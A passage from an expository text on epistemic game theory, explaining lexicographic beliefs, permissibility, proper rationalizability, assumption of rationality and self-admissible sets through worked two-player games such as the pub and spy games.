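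The same picture shows why common full belief in each of two properties implies common full belief in both together. If every reachable type has P and every reachable type has Q, then every reachable type has both. One can therefore state conditions on Bob's caution and on his other beliefs separately. Dekel and Siniscalchi point out that this implication can fail for belief with high probability. Ann might give probability 0.95 to Bob being cautious and 0.95 to his having some other property, but only 0.9 to his having both.

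### Why a cautious player cannot fully believe in rationality

A choice is rational for a type if it is optimal under that type's lexicographic belief. Ann fully believes in Bob's rationality if, in every choice-type pair she deems possible for Bob, the choice is rational for the type.

Suppose that Ann is cautious and fully believes in Bob's rationality. For any type of Bob's that she deems possible, she deems every choice of his possible with that type, because she is cautious. Each of these choices must be optimal for the type, since she fully believes in Bob's rationality, so the type is indifferent among all of his choices. Conversely, if every type that Ann deems possible is indifferent among all of Bob's choices, none of the choices she considers is irrational, so she fully believes in his rationality whether or not she is cautious.

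In Game 1, D strictly dominates C, so no type of Bob's is indifferent between the two. For this reason, Perea (2012) says in the textbook chapter *Respecting the Opponent's Preferences* that a cautious player cannot in general believe in the opponent's rationality at every level of a lexicographic belief.

Matching pennies is an exception. Each player chooses heads or tails, and Ann wins if the choices match, while Bob wins if they differ. If each gives probability 1/2 to each choice of the other, both are cautious and indifferent, and each can fully believe that the other is rational. In general, a type can express common full belief in caution and in full belief in rationality exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which both players randomize over all their strategies. If such a type exists, one can reach from it a cautious type of each player that is indifferent among all that player's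 choices. Averaging each type's measures gives a probability for every opposing choice that leaves the player indifferent, and these two sets of probabilities form the equilibrium. Conversely, if the game has such an equilibrium, a model with one type per player, whose only measure is the opponent's equilibrium strategy, meets the condition.

This makes the condition useless for prediction, because either no type can satisfy it or, as the one-type model shows, every choice is optimal for some type that satisfies it.

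The argument assumes that Ann knows Bob's payoffs. If she also considers types with other payoffs possible, each choice can be optimal for some type. Caution is a property of Bob's type alone, so Ann can fully believe that he is cautious without ruling out any of his choices. But his rationality also depends on his choice, so when she knows his payoffs, full belief in his rationality would rule some choices out. Primary belief avoids this by restricting only Ann's first measure, which may give positive probability to a choice and type only if the choice is optimal for the type. Perea describes this as a rather weak version of belief in rationality, because it does not restrict her later measures.

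### Permissible choices

A choice is permissible if it is optimal for a type that expresses common full belief in caution and in primary belief in the opponent's rationality. The permissible choices are those that survive the procedure of Dekel and Fudenberg, which deletes all weakly dominated strategies of both players once and then repeatedly deletes strictly dominated ones.

One half of the proof shows that every permissible choice survives. Because Ann is cautious, any choice that is optimal for her is admissible and survives the first round. She also fully believes that Bob is cautious and primarily believes that he is rational, so her first measure gives positive probability only to his admissible choices. Her optimal choice must maximize expected utility under that measure, since later measures only break ties. It is therefore a best reply to a belief about Bob's admissible choices,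 so no strategy strictly dominates it once his inadmissible choices are deleted. The same argument applies to Bob, and each further order of belief gives one more round of strict deletion.

Further rounds of weak deletion do not follow. Ann's first measure need not give positive probability to all of Bob's surviving choices. Her later measures, which break ties, may put a choice that makes no sense for Bob ahead of one that does.

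For the other half, take a strategy of Ann's that survives to the end. No strategy strictly dominates it in the final game, so it is a best reply there to some probability measure p on Bob's surviving strategies. It is still a best reply to p when Ann's deleted strategies are included, since for each of these some surviving strategy does at least as well against p. Because it is admissible in the original game, it is also a best reply to some measure q that gives all of Bob's strategies positive probability. It is therefore optimal under the lexicographic belief with p first and q second.

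The model has one type for each surviving strategy of either player, and each type holds such a belief. The first level of the belief pairs each opposing strategy with the type for which it is optimal. The second level spreads the probability of each opposing strategy over all the types already considered. Every type in this model is cautious and has primary belief in rationality, so every type expresses common full belief in both. The construction also proves that permissible choices exist in every finite game, because the procedure never deletes a player's last strategy.

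The first half of the proof uses only opponent types that have positive probability under the first measure. Replacing full belief in caution with primary belief at every order would therefore leave the permissible choices unchanged.

Permissibility gives an answer in the games that were problematic for Samuelson. In his game with no consistent pair of strategy sets, Top weakly dominates Bottom, and once Bottom is deleted, Left strictly dominates Right, so Ann chooses Top and Bob chooses Left. In the game where each player's first strategy yields 3 or 1 and the second yields 3 or 0, one round of weak deletion leaves both players with their first strategy. Ann can be certain at her first level that Bob will play Left in the first game, or his first strategy in the second game, and still have a reason to prefer an admissible choice.

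Game 2, which both Liu and Perea use, shows what permissibility leaves open. The first three rows of the table give Ann's payoffs, and the last row gives Bob's, which depend only on his own choice.

| Game 2 | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff from A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann's payoff from B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann's payoff from C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob's payoff | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In Perea's story, Ann wants to read in one of three pubs without meeting Bob. Her choices A, B and C are the same pubs as Bob's choices D, E and F, in that order. Ann gets 1 if she avoids Bob and 0 otherwise. Bob doesn't care where she is and prefers D to E and E to F.

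The first round deletes E and F, which D strictly dominates. All three of Ann's choices are admissible; A, for example, is her best reply if Bob goes to D with probability 0.2 and to each of the other pubs with probability 0.4. Against D alone, A gives her 0 while B and C each give her 1, so the next round deletes A. B and C are permissible, and the following model contains a type for each. All types in the model express common full belief in caution and in primary belief in rationality.

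| Type | Belief | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's α | D, then E, then F, all with β | C |
| Ann's α′ | D, then E with probability 1/3 and F with probability 2/3, all with β′ | B |
| Bob's β | C, then B, then A, all with α | D |
| Bob's β′ | B, then A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, all with α′ | D |

Perea also applies the procedure to a larger game. Ann hides from Bob in one of 25 chambers arranged in a five-by-five square. Bob searches one chamber and finds her if she is there or in an adjacent chamber, including diagonally. Hiding in a corner weakly dominates hiding right next to it, because any search that finds her in the corner also finds her next to it. The first round leaves Ann with the corners, the midpoints of the sides and the center, and Bob with the nine inner chambers. All of Bob's remaining searches would find Ann in the center, so tossing a coin to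 choose between two opposite corners strictly dominates hiding in the center. Once Ann no longer hides in the center, searching it would never find her, and Bob does strictly better by choosing at random among the four inner chambers nearest the corners.

The procedure stops there, with eight chambers for each player. Iterated admissibility eliminates more, leaving Ann only the corners and Bob only the four inner chambers next to them. Hiding at the midpoint of a side is permissible for Ann because her later measures may give weight to Bob searching the corner itself, even though searching further in is always at least as good for him.

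### Other foundations for the same procedure

Dekel and Fudenberg modeled small doubts about payoffs by sequences of games in which the probability that a player's payoffs differ from those of the original game shrinks to zero. A pair of strategies survives their procedure if and only if it is the limit, along some such sequence, of pairs that survive iterated admissibility. To show that every surviving pair is such a limit, they gave each player a "sane" type with the original payoffs and a "crazy" type that is indifferent among all its choices. No choice is ever dominated for a crazy Bob, so Ann must allow for all of Bob's choices after any number of rounds of deletion. This can undo a weak dominance relation that holds only once some of his choices have been deleted.

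Borgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, kept the payoffs known and used ordinary probabilities. He assumed that players maximize expected utility, that their beliefs give every opposing strategy positive probability, and that both facts are approximately common knowledge. He proved that such players choose exactly the strategies that survive the procedure. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, more broadly called the idea that iterated admissibility follows from caution and common knowledge flawed, and argued that almost common certainty of caution and rationality is the closest one can get.

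In ordinary probabilities, "almost" means believing with probability at least p, for some p close to one. Dekel and Siniscalchi show that a high enough p gives the Dekel–Fudenberg result in each game, but they find it unappealing that the required value depends on the game. In Game 2, for example, Ann will never choose A if she gives D a probability above 1/3. If going to A and avoiding Bob were worth 100 to her instead of 1, that probability would have to exceed 199/201, or about 0.99, although the order of deletions would not change. With lexicographic beliefs, a first measure that gives D probability one excludes A however large that payoff is.

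Brandenburger's own formulation also shows how close permissibility is to iterated admissibility. As Asheim and Dufwenberg explain, he required that a player deem each strategy deleted so far infinitely less likely than *some* strategy not yet deleted. Dale Stahl changed this to *every* strategy not yet deleted and obtained iterated admissibility. Stahl's stronger requirement resembles assumption of rationality. *Weak Belief and Permissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2016) instead derives permissibility from a weaker notion, called weak belief.

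### Respect of the opponent's preferences

In Game 2, B is optimal for a type that considers F before E or gives F a higher probability than E at the second level. But Bob prefers E to F whatever he believes, and if he does not go to his favorite pub, it seems natural for Ann to expect him at his second favorite. A cautious type respects the opponent's preferences if, for every opponent type it deems possible, it deems each choice infinitely more likely than any choice that opponent type likes less. A choice is properly rationalizable if it is optimal for a type that expresses common full belief in caution and in respect of preferences.

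If Ann respects Bob's preferences in Game 2, she must consider D before E and E before F. Against D, B and C are tied and both are better than A. Against E, C gives her 1 and B gives her 0, so she chooses C. In the model with four types, α and β respect the opponent's preferences, but α′ does not, because it gives E and F positive probability at the same level. Only C is properly rationalizable for Ann.

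Respect of preferences implies primary belief in rationality. If Ann's first measure gave positive probability to a choice that was not optimal for the type making it, that type would prefer another choice, and Ann would have to consider that better choice at a level before the first, which does not exist. Every properly rationalizable choice is therefore permissible, but some permissible choices, such as B in Game 2, are not properly rationalizable.

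The idea goes back to Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium of 1978, in which players make mistakes but make worse mistakes much less often than smaller ones. Schuhmacher (1999), in *Proper Rationalizability and Backward Induction*, kept these mistakes and dropped the assumption of equilibrium. In his theory each type chooses every strategy with positive probability, but a worse strategy has at most ε times the probability of a better one. He then let ε go to zero. In Game 2, Bob goes to F at most ε times as often as to E and to E at most ε times as often as to D, so C is Ann's best reply whenever ε is below one.

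Asheim defined proper rationalizability in terms of lexicographic beliefs in *Proper Consistency* (1999) and published the definition in 2001. Each of Asheim's players takes into account that the other might make a mistake, though neither does. Asheim proved that, with two players, this definition selects the same strategies as Schuhmacher's. He also showed that any strategy a player uses with positive probability in a proper equilibrium is properly rationalizable. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, so every finite game also has properly rationalizable strategies.

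One step of reasoning about Bob was enough in Game 2. Asheim also works through a game that requires several steps. It comes from *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, in which Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) used lexicographic beliefs to describe equilibria.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

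The game is symmetric. Middle weakly dominates Up, and Center weakly dominates Left. After Up and Left are deleted, no remaining strategy is strictly dominated, so Middle and Down are both permissible for Ann.

Respect of preferences lets Ann conclude more. A cautious Bob prefers Center to Left, so Ann deems Center infinitely more likely than Left, which makes Down better than Up for her. By the same reasoning, Bob prefers Right to Left. If Ann knows this, she also deems Right infinitely more likely than Left. Middle and Down give her the same payoff against Center, Down is better against Right, and Middle is better only against Left. Ann therefore chooses Down, and Bob chooses Right.

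Requiring full belief rather than primary belief changes which choices are possible here, unlike in the case of permissibility. Suppose Ann believes at her first level that Bob will choose Center. At her second level she considers a Bob who is not cautious and is certain that she will choose Up. This Bob is indifferent between Left and Center and likes Right less. Ann can respect his preferences and still consider Left before Right, which makes Middle her best choice. If Bob reasons about her in the same way, both are cautious, both respect preferences, and each primarily believes this of the other at every order. A doubt about caution that first appears at the second level is therefore enough to make Middle possible again, and only full belief excludes such a doubt.

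Respect of preferences also sharpens the prediction in Bertrand's price game, where the customer buys one unit, the cost is 2 and prices run from 2 to 10. The first round of the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure deletes 2 and 10. Each later round deletes the highest remaining price, until only 3 and 4 are left. The highest price is deleted because a firm earns more by usually undercutting it by 1 and occasionally charging 3, whichever remaining price the rival charges. Against a rival who charges 4, charging 3 earns a margin of 1 on a whole sale, and charging 4 earns a margin of 2 on half a sale. Both earn 1, so both prices are permissible.

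Suppose a firm is sure at its first level that the rival charges 4. Any rival who meets the conditions expects a price of 3 or 4 at the first level, and so prefers charging 3 to charging 5 or more. The firm must therefore consider a rival's price of 3 before any price above 4. Against 3, charging 3 earns half a unit and charging 4 earns nothing. This breaks the tie between 3 and 4, so only 3 is properly rationalizable.

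Perea points out that no procedure that only eliminates strategies can find the properly rationalizable ones in every game. In Game 2, for example, B and C earn the same once E, F and A are eliminated, so further elimination can't distinguish between them. According to Dekel and Siniscalchi, Schuhmacher's procedure finds only some of the properly rationalizable strategies, and an algorithm that Perea published in 2011 finds them all. The algorithm accumulates restrictions on each player's possible preferences and uses them to restrict the order in which the opponent considers that player's choices.

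The order of mistakes can also lead to a different result from iterated admissibility. Asheim shows this with a simplified version of a trade game that Doron Sonsino and colleagues designed for an experiment. A good is in state a, b or c with equal probability. If Ann and Bob both accept the trade, Ann loses 9 in state a, gains 6 in b and loses 3 in c, and Bob gets the opposite. Ann learns only whether the state is a, and Bob learns only whether it is c.

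It seems clear that Ann and Bob should not trade. Ann should refuse in state a. If Bob knows this, he should refuse when the state is a or b, because trade could happen only in b, where he loses 6. Ann should then refuse in b and c as well, because trade could happen only in c. Iterated admissibility gives the same result.

But suppose Ann refuses in every state and expects Bob to accept only in c. She would then lose nothing by accepting in a, because Bob would refuse, but she could lose 3 by accepting in b and c. If Bob respects these preferences, he deems it infinitely more likely that she accepts by mistake in a than in b and c. He should therefore accept in a and b, since her mistake would probably bring him 9. If Ann instead expects Bob to accept in every state, she should accept in b and c, where she gains 6 or loses 3. Asheim gives a model in which these choices all meet the conditions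 of proper rationalizability, and uses it to question how robust the no-trade argument is. The example also shows how much the condition assumes about mistakes. Bob has to trust that the worse a mistake is for Ann, the less likely she is to make it, but a confused Ann might err in other ways.

### Fully permissible sets and perfect equilibrium

Asheim and Dufwenberg (2003), in *Admissibility and Common Belief*, refine permissibility differently. In one of their games, Up and Middle each give Ann 1 whatever Bob does, and Down gives her 0. If Ann plays Up, Bob gets 1 from either Left or Right. If she plays Middle, he gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, and if she plays Down, he gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right. Right is permissible because Bob's primary belief can be that Ann plays Up, with Down ranked ahead of Middle. To exclude Right, Asheim and Dufwenberg let players reason about the whole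 set of choices that is reasonable for the opponent. Bob must rank every strategy in Ann's set ahead of every strategy outside it. Her set is Up and Middle, so Bob chooses Left. They call the sets that survive this reasoning fully permissible. They derive these sets from common full belief that each player prefers one strategy to another only when it weakly dominates the other, either against all opposing strategies or against those in the sets that the player deems possible for the opponent. In Game 2, Ann's set is B and C, since neither dominates the other against D, so full permissibility does not reproduce the finer ranking given by respect of preferences.

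Permissibility also has an equilibrium counterpart, Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium of 1975, which is the limit of situations where players make every possible mistake with a small probability. In 2012 Perea characterized it for two players by adding correct beliefs to common full belief in caution and in primary belief in rationality. With more players, all of Ann's opponents must also share the same belief about her, and each player's beliefs about different opponents must be independent. Bach and Cabessa (2023), in *Lexicographic Agreeing to Disagree and Perfect Equilibrium*, meet both requirements by starting from a common prior. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same prior cannot have different posterior beliefs if those beliefs are common knowledge. Bach and Cabessa find that with lexicographic beliefs this holds in general only for the first measure, and that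 players can knowingly disagree about the later ones. Full agreement requires a further condition on how the levels of the prior treat the players' private information. In this setting they characterize perfect equilibrium by common knowledge of the players' beliefs about each other's choices, together with primary belief in caution and in rationality. Players only need to hold these primary beliefs about each other, without the infinite series of higher-order beliefs that defines permissibility.

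## Assumption of rationality and iterated admissibility, 2008

Permissibility allows only one round of weak deletion, because primary belief in rationality restricts only a player's first measure. In 2008 Brandenburger and colleagues replaced primary belief with a stronger condition, assumption of rationality, under which Alice considers everything a rational Bob might do infinitely more likely than everything else. The resulting choices depend on which types the model contains. In a rich enough model, they are the iteratively admissible ones, but smaller models can support others.

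### Rationality with full support

Brandenburger and colleagues use type structures, which resemble the finite models above but can contain infinitely many types. The measures in a type's belief must not overlap. A state of the world specifies a strategy and a type for each player.

A strategy-type pair is rational if the strategy is optimal under the type's belief and that belief has full support, and so rules nothing out. In an infinite structure, a belief may be unable to give every pair positive probability, so full support means that every nonempty open set of pairs has positive probability under at least one of the belief's measures.

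This definition makes caution part of rationality, so Bob can be irrational either by choosing a strategy that is not optimal or by choosing an optimal one while ruling out some possibility. In Game 1, Bob counts as irrational if he chooses D because he is certain that Ann will choose A, even though D is his best choice whatever she does.

Only admissible strategies can belong to a rational pair. To see why, we can mix the measures of a full-support lexicographic belief into a single measure, giving each later one so little weight that it cannot reverse a strict comparison under an earlier one. A strategy that is optimal under the lexicographic belief is also optimal under the mixture. Because the mixture gives every opposing strategy positive probability, the strategy is admissible.

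### Assuming an event

Ann assumes an event E if she deems every part of it possible and infinitely more likely than everything outside it. If her measures p₁, …, p_K have full support and do not overlap, she assumes E exactly when there is a level j with these three properties:

- p_k(E) = 1 for every k up to j.
- p_k(E) = 0 for every k after j.
- Every open set that intersects E has an intersection with E to which some measure gives positive probability.

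Suppose Ann's belief about three states consists of three measures, which give probability one to x, z and y in that order. She primarily believes {x, y}, because her first measure gives it probability one. But she does not assume {x, y}, because her second measure gives it probability zero and her third gives it probability one. She considers z infinitely more likely than y, although y belongs to the event and z does not. She assumes only {x}, {x, z} and the set of all three states, and she fully believes only the last of these.

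Two axioms on Ann's preferences characterize assumption. The first, Strict Determination, requires that whenever Ann strictly prefers one bet to another conditional on E, she also prefers it unconditionally. The second, Nontriviality, requires that conditional on any part of E, she strictly prefers some bet to another. In the example, {x, y} violates the first axiom. Conditional on {x, y}, Ann prefers a bet that pays 1 in state y to a bet that pays 1 in state z, since the second can't pay, but unconditionally she prefers the second, because z comes before y.

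Under assumption, unlike full belief, payoffs outside E can break a tie between two bets that are equally good conditional on E. If Ann's belief in Game 1 is "D first, C second", she assumes that Bob is rational, but her payoffs against C still determine her choice.

The second property must change if measures may overlap, as in the version that Dekel and Siniscalchi present. Later measures can then give E positive probability, but within E they must equal a combination of the earlier measures. For example, someone with the measures (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) assumes the event consisting of the first two states, because the second measure also gives those states equal probability. Someone with the measures (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) does not assume it, because the second measure gives the first state a higher probability and could break a tie within the event.

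In a finite structure, the third property follows from the first two and full support. *Supplement to "Admissibility in Games"* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) gives an infinite example in which the third property fails. Bob has a type for every number from 0 to 1. L is rational for all of them, C is rational only for type 0, and R is rational for none. Ann's first measure spreads probability evenly over all types playing L, and her second spreads it evenly over all types playing C or R. The event that Bob is rational has the first two properties, but Ann gives probability zero to the single strategy-type pair in which he rationally plays C. Without the third property, the analysis would predict that Bob plays L or C and that Ann may play her strategy D. But if Ann adopted this prediction and considered C before R, D would no longer be rational for her.

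### Why the hierarchy has to be cumulative

Full belief in an event carries over to every larger event, but assumption does not. With the belief "x, then z, then y", Ann assumes {x} but not {x, y}. Brandenburger and colleagues defend this with the example of a player whose first measure spreads probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, and whose second gives probability 1/2 each to 2 and 3. She assumes that the number is between 0 and 1. To take 2 into account as well, she has to use her second measure, which gives 3 the same probability, so it would be odd for her to act as if 2 were possible and 3 were not.

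If Ann assumes each of several events, she also assumes their intersection. In a finite structure, each event she assumes consists of all the states up to some level, so of any two such events, one contains the other. The intersection is therefore the smallest of the events, which she already assumes. Brandenburger and colleagues prove the same result for countably many events in infinite structures.

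A player can assume an event without assuming a larger event that contains it, so each higher order of assumption must explicitly include the earlier ones. Let x now stand for a Bob who is rational and assumes that Ann is rational, y for a Bob who is rational but does not assume this, and z for an irrational Bob. If Ann's belief is "x, then z, then y", she assumes the event that Bob is both rational and assumes her rationality (x), but not the larger event that he is rational (x or y), because she ranks z ahead of y. Under a definition that required only the most recent condition, she would qualify for the higher order without meeting the earlier condition.

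Brandenburger and colleagues make the hierarchy cumulative. For each player, let R₁ be the set of rational strategy-type pairs, and let Rₘ₊₁ be the set of pairs in Rₘ whose type assumes the opponent's Rₘ, for each m ≥ 1. If Ann's pair is in R₃, for example, she is rational, she assumes that Bob is rational, and she assumes the joint event that Bob is rational and that he assumes she is rational. When both players' pairs are in Rₘ₊₁, there is rationality and mth-order assumption of rationality. When both are in Rₘ for every m, there is rationality and common assumption of rationality.

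### Self-admissible sets and Game 3

The strategies that players can choose under common assumption of rationality form what Brandenburger and colleagues call a self-admissible set. It combines a set of Ann's strategies with a set of Bob's, and has three properties:

- Each strategy in a player's set is admissible in the whole game.
- Each is also admissible when the opponent can choose only from the opponent's set.
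- If some mixture always gives the player the same payoff as a strategy in the set, then every strategy used in the mixture is in the set too.

In Game 1, B has the second property when Bob's set is D alone, but it lacks the first. In the following game, U has the first property but lacks the second when Bob's set is R alone.

| Game 3 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
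| D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

M is inadmissible because U weakly dominates it. Apart from the empty set, the game has three self-admissible sets: {U} × {L}, {U} × {L, R} and {D} × {R}. The first two qualify because Bob is indifferent between L and R when Ann plays U, and U is admissible against L alone and against L and R together. Combining the strategies from all three sets gives {U, D} × {L, R}, which is not self-admissible because R weakly dominates L when Ann can play only U or D.

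Iterated admissibility selects {D} × {R}. It deletes M in the first round. R then weakly dominates L, so L is deleted in the second round. D is better than U against R, so U is deleted in the third.

Brandenburger and colleagues prove that, in any type structure, the strategies consistent with common assumption of rationality form a self-admissible set. Conversely, every self-admissible set is the set of such strategies in some type structure. To prove the first claim, they check the three properties of a self-admissible set. Ann's strategy is admissible because her type has full support. Since assumption carries over to intersections, she assumes the event that Bob meets all the conditions in the hierarchy. Her measures up to some level therefore cover exactly the strategies in Bob's set, and her strategy is optimal under those measures. Mixing them as before gives a single measure on Bob's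 whole set to which her strategy is a best reply, so it is admissible against that set. For the third property, suppose a mixture always gives Ann the same payoff as her strategy. The mixture is then optimal too, which requires every strategy in it to be optimal, so each of those strategies is rational for the same type.

One of their examples shows why the third property is necessary. One of Ann's strategies has the same payoffs as a coin toss between two others. Whenever it is rational, the other two are too. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must therefore consider all three before her one remaining strategy. He then has only one rational choice, and if Ann assumes this, she no longer wants to play the strategy equivalent to the coin toss. Yet without the third property, that strategy would belong to a self-admissible set.

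The proof of the converse uses a structure with one type for each strategy in the set, plus one type per player that lacks full support. Each type with full support has two measures. The first covers all the opponent's rational pairs, and the second covers everything else. All these types assume that the opponent is rational, so R₂ equals R₁, and by induction so does every later set.

Every finite game has a self-admissible set, because the iteratively admissible strategies always form one. Self-admissible sets therefore avoid the problem Samuelson found with consistent pairs, which do not exist in some games. In his game without a consistent pair, the only self-admissible set consists of Top and Left. In Game 1, his consistent pair is not self-admissible because it contains the inadmissible strategy B, but A and D form a self-admissible set.

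But a self-admissible set need not lie within the iteratively admissible set. In Game 3, {U} × {L} is disjoint from it. The corresponding sets for strict dominance, which Pearce called best-response sets, always lie within the set of strategies that survive repeated strict deletion, as Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler point out in *Fixed Points in Epistemic Game Theory*. They describe both kinds of set as fixed points, meaning sets that a certain operation leaves unchanged, but neither operation is monotone. For self-admissible sets, this is because enlarging Ann's set can make an admissible strategy of Bob's inadmissible, as happens to L when D is added to U.

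*Self-admissible sets* (Brandenburger and Friedenberg, 2010) analyzes the concept in well-known dynamic games such as Centipede and the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) finds that it also describes the consequences of a different condition, common cautious belief in cautious rationality, when the type structure is arbitrary.

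### How an additional type changes Bob's choice

A type structure with one type per player can support U and L in Game 3:

| Type | Belief | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's a₁ | L, then R, both with b₁ | U |
| Bob's b₁ | U, then M, then D, all with a₁ | L |

Ann assumes that Bob is rational, since she considers L before R. Bob assumes that Ann is rational, since he considers U before M and D. Both also meet every higher condition, because the sets in the hierarchy do not shrink. Neither M nor D is rational for a₁, so Bob may rank them in either order, and he chooses L because he ranks M ahead of D. If he had a second type that ranked D ahead of M, R would be rational for that type, which is how the set {U} × {L, R} arises.

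If we add a type a₂ for Ann that considers R before L, then D is rational for a₂. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must therefore consider D with a₂ before M with any type. L and R give him the same payoff against U, so he chooses R for its higher payoff against D, whichever of U and D he considers first. No additional type could make M rational, because M is inadmissible.

Now suppose Bob's only type is b₂, which considers D with a₂ first, U with a₁ second, and the other four pairs last. Only R is rational for b₂. Type a₁ still expects L, so it no longer assumes that Bob is rational, but type a₂ does. Common assumption of rationality therefore holds only when Ann has type a₂ and plays D and Bob plays R.

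Bob makes no mistake in leaving a₂ out of the first structure. Brandenburger and colleagues treat a small type structure as the context of a game, reflecting the players' past experience and the types they have learned to disregard. If Bob has good reason to think that Ann would never expect R, L is a reasonable choice. On this view, self-admissible sets are the prediction of an analyst who does not know the context.

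### Complete type structures

Iterated admissibility follows when the context of the game does not rule out any types. Brandenburger and colleagues call a type structure complete if, for each player, it contains every full-support belief about the opponent's strategies and types, and at least one belief without full support. Such a structure must be infinite because there are infinitely many full-support beliefs, but they prove that one exists for every finite game.

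Their second theorem is that, in a complete type structure, the strategies consistent with rationality and mth-order assumption of rationality are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility. In Game 3, rationality alone leaves U and D for Ann and both strategies for Bob. First-order assumption removes L, because Bob must consider D before M. Second-order assumption then removes U, because Ann must consider R before L.

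The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose the strategies appearing in Rₘ are those that survive m rounds. If Ann's pair is in Rₘ₊₁, she assumes Bob's Rₘ, so her measures up to some level together give positive probability to exactly Bob's strategies that survive m rounds. By the mixing argument, her strategy is a best reply to a single measure that gives all of those strategies positive probability, so it survives another round.

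In the other direction, suppose that a strategy of Ann's survives m + 1 rounds. For each k from 0 to m, it is then a best reply to some measure that gives positive probability to exactly those of Bob's strategies that survive k rounds. These measures, ordered from k = m down to k = 0, form a belief for Ann once Bob's strategies are paired with types. The first measure uses pairs in Rₘ, the second uses pairs in Rₘ₋₁ but not in Rₘ, and so on, until the last uses irrational pairs. With this belief, Ann assumes each of Bob's sets from R₁ to Rₘ. Because the structure is complete, it contains the pairs needed at each step and a type of Ann's with this belief.

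As a result, Ann ranks Bob's strategies by how long they survive. Stahl had derived iterated admissibility by requiring this ranking directly, but Brandenburger and colleagues wanted to derive the ranking itself. Their theorem also gives a reason to infer that Down is less reasonable for Ann than Middle, an inference Asheim and Dufwenberg found questionable. In a complete structure, Middle is rational for some of Ann's types, while Down is rational for none. Whether this is a good reason depends on whether Bob has grounds to consider the types for which Middle is rational.

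The theorem applies to every finite m but not to common assumption of rationality, which is impossible, except in trivial games, in the complete structures that Brandenburger and colleagues construct. In any finite game, the deletion of inadmissible strategies ends after finitely many rounds, so a high enough order of assumption gives the iteratively admissible strategies. In Game 3, second-order assumption is enough.

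### The role of types without full support

The theory requires types that rule something out, which may seem strange because its players are cautious. Brandenburger and colleagues argue that if Ann considers everything possible, she should also consider it possible that Bob rules something out. A game that Pierpaolo Battigalli suggested to them shows that their results depend on such types. Dekel and Siniscalchi give the game's payoffs. Bob's payoffs, in the last row, depend only on his own choice.

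| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff from U | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ann's payoff from M | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ann's payoff from D | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob's payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 |

L is strictly dominated for Bob, who always gets 1 from either C or R. Iterated admissibility removes only L, so D should be possible for Ann under assumption of rationality of every order. If a measure gives L probability zero, D is optimal only if C and R are equally likely, and then U and M are optimal too. If it gives L positive probability, D is optimal only if R also has positive probability.

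Suppose that D is rational for Ann and that she assumes Bob is rational. Because L is never rational, her first measure gives it probability zero. Until L appears, each measure must make C and R equally likely, which leaves her three strategies tied. D must therefore be optimal under the first measure that gives L positive probability, and this measure must also give R positive probability. But if Ann assumes that Bob is rational, no measure can give positive probability to both rational and irrational play by him. Since L is irrational, Bob's play of R under this measure must be irrational too. R is optimal for him whatever he believes, so he can be irrational only if he rules something out.

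The theory departs from common full belief in caution by allowing types without full support. In a finite structure with such types, a rational Ann can assume that Bob considers everything possible, but she cannot fully believe it. If every type had to have full support, the strategies consistent with common assumption of rationality would still form a self-admissible set, but not every self-admissible set could arise. Brandenburger and colleagues left open which ones could.

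### Comparison with respect of preferences

Assumption of rationality and respect of preferences both strengthen primary belief in rationality. Assumption separates what could be rational from what could not, without restricting the order of irrational choices. Respect of preferences orders all the choices of each type that Ann deems possible, but it does not require her to deem any particular type possible.

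In Game 3, U and L are properly rationalizable, although iterated admissibility deletes both. The cautious types a₁ and b₁ in the one-type structure show this. Ann believes "L, then R", so she prefers U to M and M to D. Bob considers her strategies in that order, so he prefers L to R, and Ann considers L first. D and R are also properly rationalizable, with the beliefs "R, then L" for Ann and "D, then U, then M" for Bob. Respect of preferences therefore does not decide between (U, L) and (D, R). Under (U, L), Bob even has a reason to rank M ahead of D if he respects Ann's preferences, because M is the smaller mistake when she expects L.

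Conversely, iteratively admissible strategies are not always properly rationalizable. Brandenburger and colleagues did not know in 2008 whether they were, but Game 2 is a counterexample. In this game, Ann chooses one of three pubs and tries to avoid Bob. Assumption of rationality requires her to consider D first but does not restrict how she ranks E and F, so iterated admissibility leaves her with both B and C. Of these, only C is properly rationalizable.

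In a variation that Perea calls the spy game, the two concepts lead to different choices for Ann. Her payoffs are the same as in Game 2, but Bob suspects her of having an affair and gets an additional 3 if he can spy on her, which he can do from F if she is at A and from D if she is at C. D is still always better for him than E, but F is now his best choice if he expects Ann at A. If Ann assumes that Bob is rational, she considers both D and F before E, so she goes to B, the only pub where she would not meet him if he chose D or F.

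Respect of preferences leads Ann to a different choice. Bob prefers D to E, so Ann considers D before E and prefers B to A. Bob knows this and considers B before A, which makes spying from F unattractive and E better for him than F. Ann therefore considers F last and goes to C. In the spy game, no belief of Ann's can satisfy the conditions for both proper rationalizability and iterated admissibility, although Liu describes the two as compatible refinements of permissibility.

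### Perea's finite version

Complete type structures are large mathematical objects, and Perea's textbook gives a definition of assumption for finite models. As Liu states it, a cautious type of Ann's assumes Bob's rationality, or expresses 1-fold assumption of rationality, if it meets two conditions:

- For every choice of Bob's that is optimal for some cautious belief, Ann deems possible a type of Bob's for which that choice is optimal.
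- Ann deems every pair consisting of a cautious type and a choice optimal for it infinitely more likely than every pair that is not of this kind.

For higher orders, a cautious type expresses (n + 1)-fold assumption of rationality if it meets two similar conditions:

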